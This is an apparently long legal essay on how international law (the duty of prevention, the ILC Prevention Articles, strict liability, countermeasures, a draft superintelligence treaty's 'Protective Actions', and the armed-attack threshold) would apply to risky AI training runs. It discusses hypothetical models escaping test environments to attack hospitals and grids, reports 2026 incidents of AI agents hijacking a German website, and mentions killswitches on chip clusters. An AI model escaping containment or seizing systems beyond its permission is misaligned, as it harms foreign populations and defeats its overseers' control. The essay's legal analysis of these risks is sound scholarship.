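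In July 2025 the Court applied the duty to climate change in an advisory opinion. It rejected some states' argument that the duty covers only direct harm across a border, because its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons had already extended the duty to areas beyond any state's control. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains that states owe the duty to the international community as a whole.

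The Court's climate opinion helps with the accident case, in which a model might harm every country at once. But the Court set a "stringent" standard of care because science had "indisputably established" the risk to the climate, whereas experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The opinion also concerns the environment, while an escaped model might mainly damage computer networks. *Corfu Channel* is more useful here because the duty it recognized protects the rights of other states in general. Governments disagree about how far that duty applies to computer networks. France and Germany accept a duty not to let others use their territory for harmful cyber operations, while Israel and New Zealand have doubted that it is binding law.

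### What makes an activity hazardous

The most detailed account of the duty is the International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a set of nineteen articles separate from the Commission's Articles on state responsibility. Pemmaraju reports that the UN General Assembly only took note of these Prevention Articles, and states have not turned them into a treaty. They therefore bind states only where they reflect customary law. The basic duty of prevention is customary law, and the Court said in *Pulp Mills* that the duty to assess the environmental impact of risky industrial projects may be too. The articles' exact time limits probably are not.

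Article 1 covers activities that international law does not prohibit but that risk causing significant harm to another state through their "physical consequences". The activity must take place on a state's territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control. The two states need not share a border. A government can begin with a safety complaint under the Prevention Articles and still argue later that the activity was prohibited all along.

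Article 2 defines risk by both the likelihood and the severity of harm, so it covers a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disaster. "Significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be serious. A 1 per cent chance that a model will disable hospitals across a continent would count, but not the same chance that it will slow a foreign shop's website. The law of self-defence is very different, because a small chance of catastrophe does not show that an attack is coming.

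The risk is also judged objectively, by what a properly informed observer would have recognised, so a company's sincere belief that its model is safe does not settle the question. An activity can also become hazardous after it has begun. The Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous. Similarly, an ordinary training run might come within the Prevention Articles when the model first breaks out of its test environment.

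The Commission considered listing hazardous activities but decided against it, because new technology would soon make any list out of date and the danger usually depends on how and where people carry out the activity. The lack of a list suits AI well, since the size of a training run is only a rough guide to what the model will be able to do. It also leaves room for argument about which runs a government must control.

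### Does software have physical consequences?

The Commission required physical consequences mainly to exclude harm from monetary, social or economic policy. If a central bank raises interest rates and causes a recession in a neighbouring country, the Prevention Articles do not apply. The harm must arise from the nature of the activity, "not from an intervening policy decision".

Some effects of training plainly qualify. *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers* applies the duty to the carbon emissions and water use of data centres that companies build abroad. But a harmless model can use as much water as a dangerous one, and governments fear superintelligence for other reasons.

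The Commission's example of a weapons stockpile is more helpful. Storing weapons does not mean anyone will use them in war, so the danger of such use falls outside the Prevention Articles. The Articles do cover the danger that the explosives might blow up by accident. The dominance case resembles the use of stockpiled weapons in war, because most of the harm would come from a government's later decision to use its model. The accident case resembles an accidental explosion, because the harm would come from properties of the model that nobody intended to release.

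A host state could object that an escaped model, unlike an explosive, chooses what to do, and that this choice is the intervening decision. The objection is not very persuasive, because the Commission was excluding harm that results from government policy, and no government decides anything when a model escapes. The Commission's wording is a more difficult problem. The Commission wrote of consequences that follow from "a natural law" and of activities with "a physical quality", which fits smoke and radiation better than software. A host state could plausibly argue that the Prevention Articles do not cover the model, even if it causes deaths.

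If the Prevention Articles do cover it, the harm must still be to people, property or the environment. Crashed airliners would qualify, but the harm in most of the 2026 incidents would not. In the spring of that year, for example, OpenAI agents hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents, as EJIL: Talk! reports. That intrusion is hard to call significant harm to Germany. Lost data is a borderline case, because the Articles do not say whether data counts as property. A victim state with only digital losses would do better to rely on *Corfu Channel*, which does not require physical consequences.

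### Do states already have to regulate AI?

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that international law already requires states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They begin with the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. They combine it with the human right to life, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them.

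The argument does not require proof that disaster is likely. Druzin and colleagues accept that most experts who warn of extinction do not call it probable, and that scientists have no consensus on the risk. They also accept that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. The climate opinion gives them some support, because the Court treated precautionary measures as part of due diligence, at least for the environment. But the Court has not applied the principle to AI.

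States owe human rights duties, including those under the right to life, mainly to people on their territory or under their jurisdiction, so a foreign government may struggle to claim a breach on behalf of its own citizens. This matters less for extinction than for other dangers, because a model that could kill everyone threatens the host state's population too. The larger difficulty is that the right to life does not determine whether a duty to act against AI risk would require a licensing system, a safety test or a complete ban.

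Precaution also does not support military strikes. It is a reason to regulate on incomplete evidence, because an unnecessary safety test does little harm compared with a catastrophe. Bombing a data centre on incomplete evidence would cause certain harm to prevent harm that might never happen, and it could start a war.

Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* starts from the general law, arguing that international rules apply whatever the technology and that due diligence may help define what states and companies should do to prevent harm from AI. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026), however, questions whether treaties could govern something so widespread, and recommends narrower agreements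 on particular problems such as autonomous weapons. Such agreements would be useful because a general duty of care, though already available without a treaty, gives governments very little guidance on what to do in a particular case.

### What the host state would owe in the accident case

Suppose a company plans a training run, and its engineers estimate a 2 per cent chance that the model will escape and disable hospitals and power grids in many countries. If the Prevention Articles apply, the company needs its government's permission under Article 6 before starting, and again for a major change, such as connecting the model to the internet. The government must also review risky runs that are already under way, and it can withdraw permission if the company breaks the conditions. American practice falls short of this because the June 2026 executive order on advanced models does not authorise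 compulsory licensing.

Before the government decides, it needs an assessment of the possible harm abroad. Article 7 lets the company prepare the assessment, but the Commission expects the government to have an authority evaluate it and to accept responsibility for the conclusions. Assessing the harm is harder for AI than for a chemical plant, because the first assessment would have to rely on earlier models, and the government would need to update it as test results came in.

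If the assessment finds a significant risk, Article 8 requires the government to notify the states likely to be affected and send them the technical information behind the finding. It must then wait up to six months for their replies before authorising the run. It would have to notify almost every country, perhaps through an international organisation. Six months can be longer than the run, so a company racing its competitors would probably resist the wait.

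Secrecy is another likely source of conflict. Article 14 allows the host to withhold industrial secrets and information vital to national security, but the host must still describe the general risk and the kind and extent of the possible harm. It could keep the model's design secret, but it would have to tell other countries that the model might escape and attack their hospitals.

During the run, the host must keep monitoring the danger, share new information and have emergency plans. If an emergency occurs, Article 17 requires the host to warn the states in danger without delay. A government cannot do this if its companies take weeks to report, as OpenAI did with Australia, so it would need a law requiring them to report at once.

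All these steps must meet the same standard of care, which the Commission describes as that expected of "a good Government". The standard is higher for more dangerous activities and for wealthier states, and the countries that host the most advanced developers could not plead a lack of resources. After pollution from the Swiss chemical company Sandoz poured into the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland acknowledged that it had failed to regulate its industry with due diligence. A host state whose company's model wrecked foreign power grids might have to make a similar admission. If it denied fault, the Commission would place the heavier burden of proof on the host rather than on the complaining states.

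### What a neighbour could demand

If a neighbour learns about the run from a leak or its own intelligence service rather than from the host, Article 11 allows it to ask the host to reconsider whether it should have given notice. The neighbour must have reasonable grounds and set them out in writing, and the Commission requires more than "a vague and unsubstantiated apprehension". Test records showing repeated escapes would be enough, but a general fear of superintelligence probably would not.

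If the host still refuses to give notice, it must explain why, and the neighbour can insist on consultations. While these continue, the neighbour can request feasible safety measures and, "where appropriate", suspension of the training run for a reasonable period. This comes closer than anything else in existing law to what a frightened government wants, because the government could get a pause without proving that anyone planned an attack.

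But the pause would be temporary, because the neighbour has no veto. Both states must seek a fair balance between their interests, considering the benefits of the model, the likely harm and the cost of prevention. They should also consider the standards the neighbour applies to its own comparable activities. China could hardly demand that an American company disconnect its models from the internet during training if Chinese companies did not do the same. If the talks fail, the host may authorise the run, though it must still take the neighbour's interests into account.

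If the states cannot agree within six months on how to settle their dispute, either can require a fact-finding commission under Article 19. Each side nominates one member, and those two choose a neutral chair. The commission's findings are not binding, and the company may have finished the model before the commission reports. The International Court of Justice could act faster if it had jurisdiction, because it can issue binding orders while it considers a case. But neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general jurisdiction.

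### Liability without fault

Under a duty of due diligence, a state that took proper care owes nothing if an accident still happens. Under strict liability, whoever creates the danger must pay for the damage even if they did nothing wrong. The clearest example between states is the 1972 Space Liability Convention. A state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage the object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, and the victim does not have to prove carelessness. The state whose territory the object was launched from is also liable, even if a private company owns the object.

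In January 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about C$6 million, mainly for search and clean-up, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay C$3 million. The two governments did not need to decide whether Soviet engineers had been negligent.

The table shows how the two approaches would apply to a company's training run, assuming the rules cover the kind of harm involved.

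| What happens | Duty of due diligence | Strict liability of the host state |
|---|---|---|
| The host takes proper care, but the model escapes and kills people abroad | The host owes no compensation | The host must pay |
| The host is careless, and the model escapes and kills people abroad | The host must repair the harm its carelessness caused | The host must pay |
| The host is careless, but nothing happens | The host may have breached its duties to assess the risk and notify others | The host has nothing to pay for |

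No treaty makes states strictly liable for AI, and neither does general international law. Pemmaraju recounts that Julio Barbosa, who led the International Law Commission's work from 1985 to 1996, first proposed strict liability for states. After opponents objected that the activities were lawful, Barbosa proposed that a state should be liable for its own lack of diligence, while the operator, usually a company, should be liable without fault. The Commission's 2006 principles on compensation also place liability mainly on operators. The principles have the same scope as the Prevention Articles, so victims of an escaped model would again have to show physical consequences.

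States could copy the space convention for AI. The convention works partly because investigators can usually identify a fallen satellite and its owner. They would find it harder to trace an attack to a model that had copied itself across several countries, particularly if other developers were training similar ones. Under strict liability, claimants would still have to prove whose model did the damage, though they would not have to prove carelessness.

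Domestic liability might work faster than a treaty, but Weil thinks existing law does not do enough. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), Weil proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

### When compensation comes too late

The main objection to treating dangerous training as a hazardous activity is that nobody can compensate the victims of an irreversible catastrophe. If a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Liability would also be too weak a deterrent for disasters short of extinction. A company worth $500 billion that caused $50 trillion of damage could pay for only 1 per cent of it. The other 99 per cent would give the company no extra reason to be careful, because it cannot lose more than it has.

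The Commission makes a milder version of the same point when it prefers prevention to compensation, because money often cannot restore what an accident destroys. The host therefore has to assess the risk, give notice and take precautions while the model is still in training, and it can breach these duties even if no harm follows. In 2015 the International Court of Justice held that Costa Rica had broken the law by building a road along a border river without first assessing the environmental impact, although Nicaragua had not proved significant harm.

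A breach of the duty to prevent the harm itself may be harder to establish before the harm occurs. In the genocide case between Bosnia and Serbia, the Court held that a state must act as soon as it learns of a serious risk of genocide, but breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide then takes place. If the same reasoning applies to AI, a neighbour complaining during training would have a stronger claim about a missing assessment or warning than about the host's failure to prevent a catastrophe that had not happened.

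A host might also complete every step carefully and still let the training run go ahead with a 2 per cent chance of disaster. The Prevention Articles require it to minimise the risk, but they do not set a maximum acceptable risk. For a chemical plant, it may be reasonable to weigh the risks against jobs and useful products. That is much harder to defend when everyone on Earth bears the risk and most of them will never share in the company's profits.

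### Countermeasures without force

If the host breaches its duties, an injured state can respond with countermeasures, which Just Security lists among the remedies for wrongs involving AI. For example, the injured state might suspend an agreement that gives the host's airlines landing rights, or withhold chip-making equipment that a trade treaty obliges it to supply.

Under the Commission's Articles on state responsibility, the injured state must normally call on the host to comply and offer to negotiate before taking a countermeasure. The countermeasure must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and it must end once the host complies. The injured state acts at its own risk, because the countermeasure is unlawful if the host had in fact done everything the law required.

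States that the breach has not specially affected can still demand that the host stop if the host owes its duty to the whole international community, but the Articles on state responsibility leave open whether they may also take countermeasures. In the accident case, most countries would be in danger before the model escaped but none would have suffered damage, so it might be unclear which counted as injured.

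Countermeasures may not involve the threat or use of force, however serious the host's breach, so a missile strike would still be unlawful. The Court took a strict view of forcible self-help in the *Corfu Channel* case. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, partly to secure evidence. The Court held that Albania had breached its duty to warn, but that the sweep had still violated Albania's sovereignty.

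## Could states agree to treat forbidden training as an attack?

States made the rules on force and can change them. They could amend the UN Charter, but an amendment needs ratification by two thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. A smaller group could sign a treaty that bans dangerous training and lets its members use force against anyone who breaks the ban. Governments might also gradually come to a general agreement that some training is an armed attack under Article 51.

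### A draft ban on superintelligence

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, published a full draft of such a treaty in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they imagine a coalition led by the United States and China, but accept that governments do not yet have the political will to form one.

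The parties would promise not to develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows which training run would produce such a system, so the parties would also ban every run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The parties would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train.

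The limit is low enough that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which anyone has been able to download since January 2025, took about four times as much computation. The researchers chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how large a run has to be before it produces dangerous abilities, and they think setting the limit too high could be disastrous. Under Article II, other states must assume that anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. They would have to assume this even about a company that secretly repeated DeepSeek's run to make a customer-service chatbot.

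### Protective Actions

Article XII of the draft agreement allows "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A party may take them if it has credible evidence that a state or anyone else is carrying out forbidden work aimed at superintelligence, or "imminently intends" to. The target does not have to be a party to the agreement.

Protective Actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, parties must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The acting state must explain publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop, and it may not annex territory or overthrow a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate or treat the action as aggression.

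No party needs permission in advance to act. An Executive Council, which at first includes only the United States and China, reviews each action afterwards. The Council decides by consensus, so it probably could not find against either country without that country's agreement.

Article XII invokes the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter, on the ground that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every party. But "imminently" refers here to the start of forbidden work, not to an attack. A party could bomb a data centre because a training run was about to begin, months before there was a model and without evidence that anyone would use it against another country. Even the contextual reading of imminence requires an attack to avert. The assumption in Article II is about what the developer is trying to build, so it does not show that the developer plans to attack anyone.

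The researchers acknowledge that similar agreements usually leave the possibility of force unstated. They would state it openly because they think the treaty depends on deterrence, which works better when everyone knows the consequences. Written rules can also limit when and how states use force. These are good reasons to be explicit if states are going to use force anyway, but they do not show that the force would be lawful.

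Their precedents do not show this either. They cite the Security Council's powers under Chapter VII, which individual states do not have. They also cite Stuxnet, which its makers never publicly defended as lawful, and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, which the Council had not expressly authorised. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a web page accompanying the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the American bombing of Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcing a treaty by force. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not authorise its members to bomb each other, and the United States justified its strikes mainly as collective self-defence of Israel.

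### The Charter and peremptory rules

Under Article 103 of the Charter, a member's Charter obligations prevail over those under any other treaty, even a later one. Article XII permits force but does not require it, so a party could obey both treaties by never using that permission. If it did bomb a data centre, it could not rely on Article XII to excuse a breach of the Charter.

A more serious obstacle is that most lawyers regard the ban on force as a peremptory rule, which states cannot set aside by agreement. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty that conflicts with such a rule is void. The Convention does not allow states to remove the conflicting clause and keep the rest. If Article XII conflicted with the ban on force, the parties could lose the limits on training as well.

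Whether such a treaty conflicts with the ban on force depends on the legal effect of consent. Governments often invite foreign troops, as Mali's interim president invited the French in 2013. Buchan and Tsagourias (2023), in *Intervention by invitation and the scope of state consent*, argue that force used with a state's consent falls outside Article 2(4). On that view, a treaty based on consent does not set the ban aside. Other lawyers think that consent only justifies or excuses what would otherwise be a breach. On their view, such a treaty is harder to defend, because a justification normally does not apply to a breach of a peremptory rule.

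Koplow (2016), in *You're Gonna Need a Bigger Boat*, considers the same problem for an imagined treaty abolishing nuclear weapons. The treaty's members would want to be able to destroy a violator's weapons even if a permanent member of the Security Council vetoed the action. Koplow notes that states may give away territory, accept intrusive inspections, or even cease to exist, as East Germany did in 1990. He reasons that a state may therefore also consent in advance to force, which would then not truly be "against" that state.

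Koplow admits that this is a close case. Advance consent matters mainly when a later government has changed its mind, because nobody would need to use force if the government still agreed to the strike. He also reports the lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck's objection that a state's freedom to merge with another does not imply freedom to agree to an invasion, because international law restricts force but not mergers. States also cannot validly agree to permit slavery or torture.

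The superintelligence treaty is harder to defend than Koplow's. He would have an international body authorise force, perhaps by a large majority of the members. Article XII of the superintelligence treaty lets each party decide for itself whether the evidence is credible, so a state that joined would be consenting to a strike even if only one other party found the evidence credible.

### Advance consent in Cyprus and Africa

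When Cyprus became independent in 1960, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed its independence and constitution. Article IV of the *Treaty of Guarantee* (1960) required them to consult each other if anyone breached the treaty. If they could not act together, each reserved "the right to take action" with the sole aim of restoring the arrangements the treaty had created. The article did not specify whether "action" included force.

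Turkey invaded Cyprus in July 1974, after a coup backed by Greece's military government. Kareklas, in *International Law on the Turkish Military Intervention of Cyprus*, calls Article IV the strongest basis for Turkey's legal argument. A legal opinion published by the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentions the opposing argument, that the treaty is void because Article IV conflicts with a peremptory rule. No court has settled the point. The coup collapsed within days, but Turkish forces went on to take more than a third of the island and stayed. Article XII's ban on annexation and regime change might be just as hard to enforce once troops had arrived.

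African states have given broader consent. Under Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act, the Union may intervene in a member state in response to war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. Opinio Juris' *Why Art. 4(h) of the AU’s Constitutive Act Does Not Support UHI* (2018) treats such intervention as consensual, because every member accepted it by ratifying the Act. Afronomicslaw's *Intervention in Response to Atrocities* reports wide disagreement over whether the Union could act lawfully without the Security Council. Article 53 of the UN Charter requires the Council's authorisation for enforcement by regional organisations, so Amvane thinks the Union needs it in principle, but would allow exceptions.

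Lawyers also disagree about whether a government can withdraw such consent when an intervention is imminent. In July 2023, soldiers overthrew Niger's elected president, and the West African bloc ECOWAS threatened to intervene. Niger had accepted a 1999 protocol that provides for intervention after a coup, but its new rulers called the threat aggression. The legal scholar Erika de Wet argues that a state that consented in advance must consent again at the time of the intervention. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that this would make the protocol pointless, because a government that has seized power is very unlikely to invite foreigners to remove it. In their view, a state that no longer consents must leave the treaty by the proper procedure. ECOWAS never sent troops, so the dispute remained theoretical.

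Buchan and Tsagourias's argument would suit an AI treaty, since a government secretly training a forbidden model would not agree to an airstrike either. But the African agreements give the decision to a regional body and cover atrocities or coups, not the possession of a technology, so they offer limited support for letting any one state attack another over a training run.

### States outside the treaty

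States could agree among themselves to treat forbidden training as an attack, but their agreement could not justify force against a state that had not consented to it. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not accepted them. A state outside the agreement would keep its ordinary rights under the UN Charter, including the right to defend itself if the members bombed its data centre.

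The draft agreement lets a party withdraw with twelve months' notice, during which it must give up its large chip clusters or make them unusable. Under Article XV, it remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves.

| Who does the forbidden training | Has it consented to force? | Could that consent justify a strike? |
|---|---|---|
| A party | Yes, when it joined | Disputed |
| A party that has given notice but not yet left | Yes, unless states can revoke such consent at any time | Disputed |
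| A former party | Only if its consent outlasts its membership | Probably not |
| A state that never joined | No | No; the attacker would have to show an actual or imminent armed attack |

Article XII is therefore weakest against states outside the agreement, which its inspections and limits do not cover. If the United States and China both wanted to stop such a state, they could ask the Security Council to authorise force, although Russia, Britain or France could veto the resolution.

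The treaty could achieve a lot against its members without Article XII. Forbidden training would breach the treaty, so other parties could respond with countermeasures short of force. The researchers also mention mutual "killswitches", with which the United States and China could each permanently shut off the other's chip clusters. Another option is chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. A state can far more easily agree to a switch in its own data centre than to being bombed in the future, and if the switch works, nobody needs to decide whether the training was an attack.

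### How cyber operations became possible armed attacks

A change in how states read Article 51 could apply to every UN member, but it would need very broad support. Under the Vienna Convention, later practice counts in interpreting a treaty if it shows that the parties agree on its meaning. *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024) traces a recent shift of this kind.

In 2007, hostile cyber operations, mostly from Russian territory, hit Estonia, and government lawyers could not readily say whether they amounted to force or an armed attack. The first *Tallinn Manual* concluded in 2013 that cyber operations could be either. UN expert groups that included all the Security Council's permanent members agreed in 2013, 2015 and 2021 that the Charter applies to cyber operations, and the General Assembly endorsed their reports. Cuba warned in 2017 that accepting self-defence against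 cyber operations would bring in the "Law of the Jungle". But more and more governments published positions that accepted it, and in January 2024 the African Union's 55 members adopted a common position that did the same.

These governments judge a cyber operation by its consequences. New Zealand's example of an armed attack is an operation that disables a nuclear reactor's cooling system, causing serious damage and loss of life. Singapore would also count an operation that causes a long-term outage of its critical infrastructure. France would add together the effects of several smaller, coordinated attacks. The Netherlands observed that states had not agreed on whether an operation is an armed attack if it causes very serious harm but no deaths or physical damage.

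These states are also cautious about self-defence against attacks that have not begun. Australia takes one of the broadest views, because a cyber attack might come in "a split-second". Australia would let a state act at its last opportunity to defend itself, but only against an attacker "clearly committed to launching an armed attack". The African Union's members call anticipatory self-defence controversial and lean towards a strict reading of Article 51.

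To treat cyberattacks as armed attacks, governments only had to accept that code could cause the same kind of damage as bombs. The International Court of Justice had already held in 1996 that the rules on force apply whatever the weapon. Treating training as an armed attack would be a much bigger change, because governments would have to stop requiring either grave effects or an attacker committed to causing them.

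### Will norms adapt?

Hendrycks and Khoja predict that norms will adapt as security officials grasp the danger of superintelligence. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They expect that once attitudes change, states will not find it difficult to justify disrupting a rival's project.

They may be right about politics. Governments came to accept nuclear deterrence, and their muted response to the 2026 attack on Iran suggests they may tolerate some strikes on dangerous programmes. But nuclear deterrence became normal without states agreeing that building a bomb is an armed attack. The law on force has also become stricter since 1930, because the Charter replaced a looser ban on war with a general ban on force.

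The countries with the most advanced AI also have strong reasons to resist the change. A government could accept that a deadly cyber operation is an armed attack without condemning anything it openly did. But if the United States accepted that advanced training is an armed attack, it would give China a legal argument for bombing American companies, and China would take the same risk by accepting it. Their positions might change if both governments came to fear losing control of AI more than losing the race to develop it.

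A disaster could speed up agreement. The Security Council recognised a right of self-defence the day after the attacks of September 2001, whereas governments took well over a decade to work out their positions on cyber operations. But if an escaped model killed thousands of people, states could judge that incident by its effects and call it an armed attack without deciding how to treat training runs that had harmed nobody.

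The best evidence that states had changed their view would be official legal positions, military manuals or alliance doctrines stating that a training run can be an armed attack before it causes harm. Speeches about the dangers of AI would not be enough. Neither would statements that AI that crashes aircraft can be an armed attack, since that is already the position on cyber operations. It would matter especially if governments that host leading developers accepted the rule for their own companies.

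The clearest test would come if a state bombed a data centre and told the Security Council that the training itself was the armed attack. If most other governments endorsed that reasoning, the interpretation of Article 51 would be changing. Silence or expressions of sympathy alone would be much weaker evidence of change. If governments condemned the strike as they condemned the Osirak raid, they would be reaffirming the present rule.
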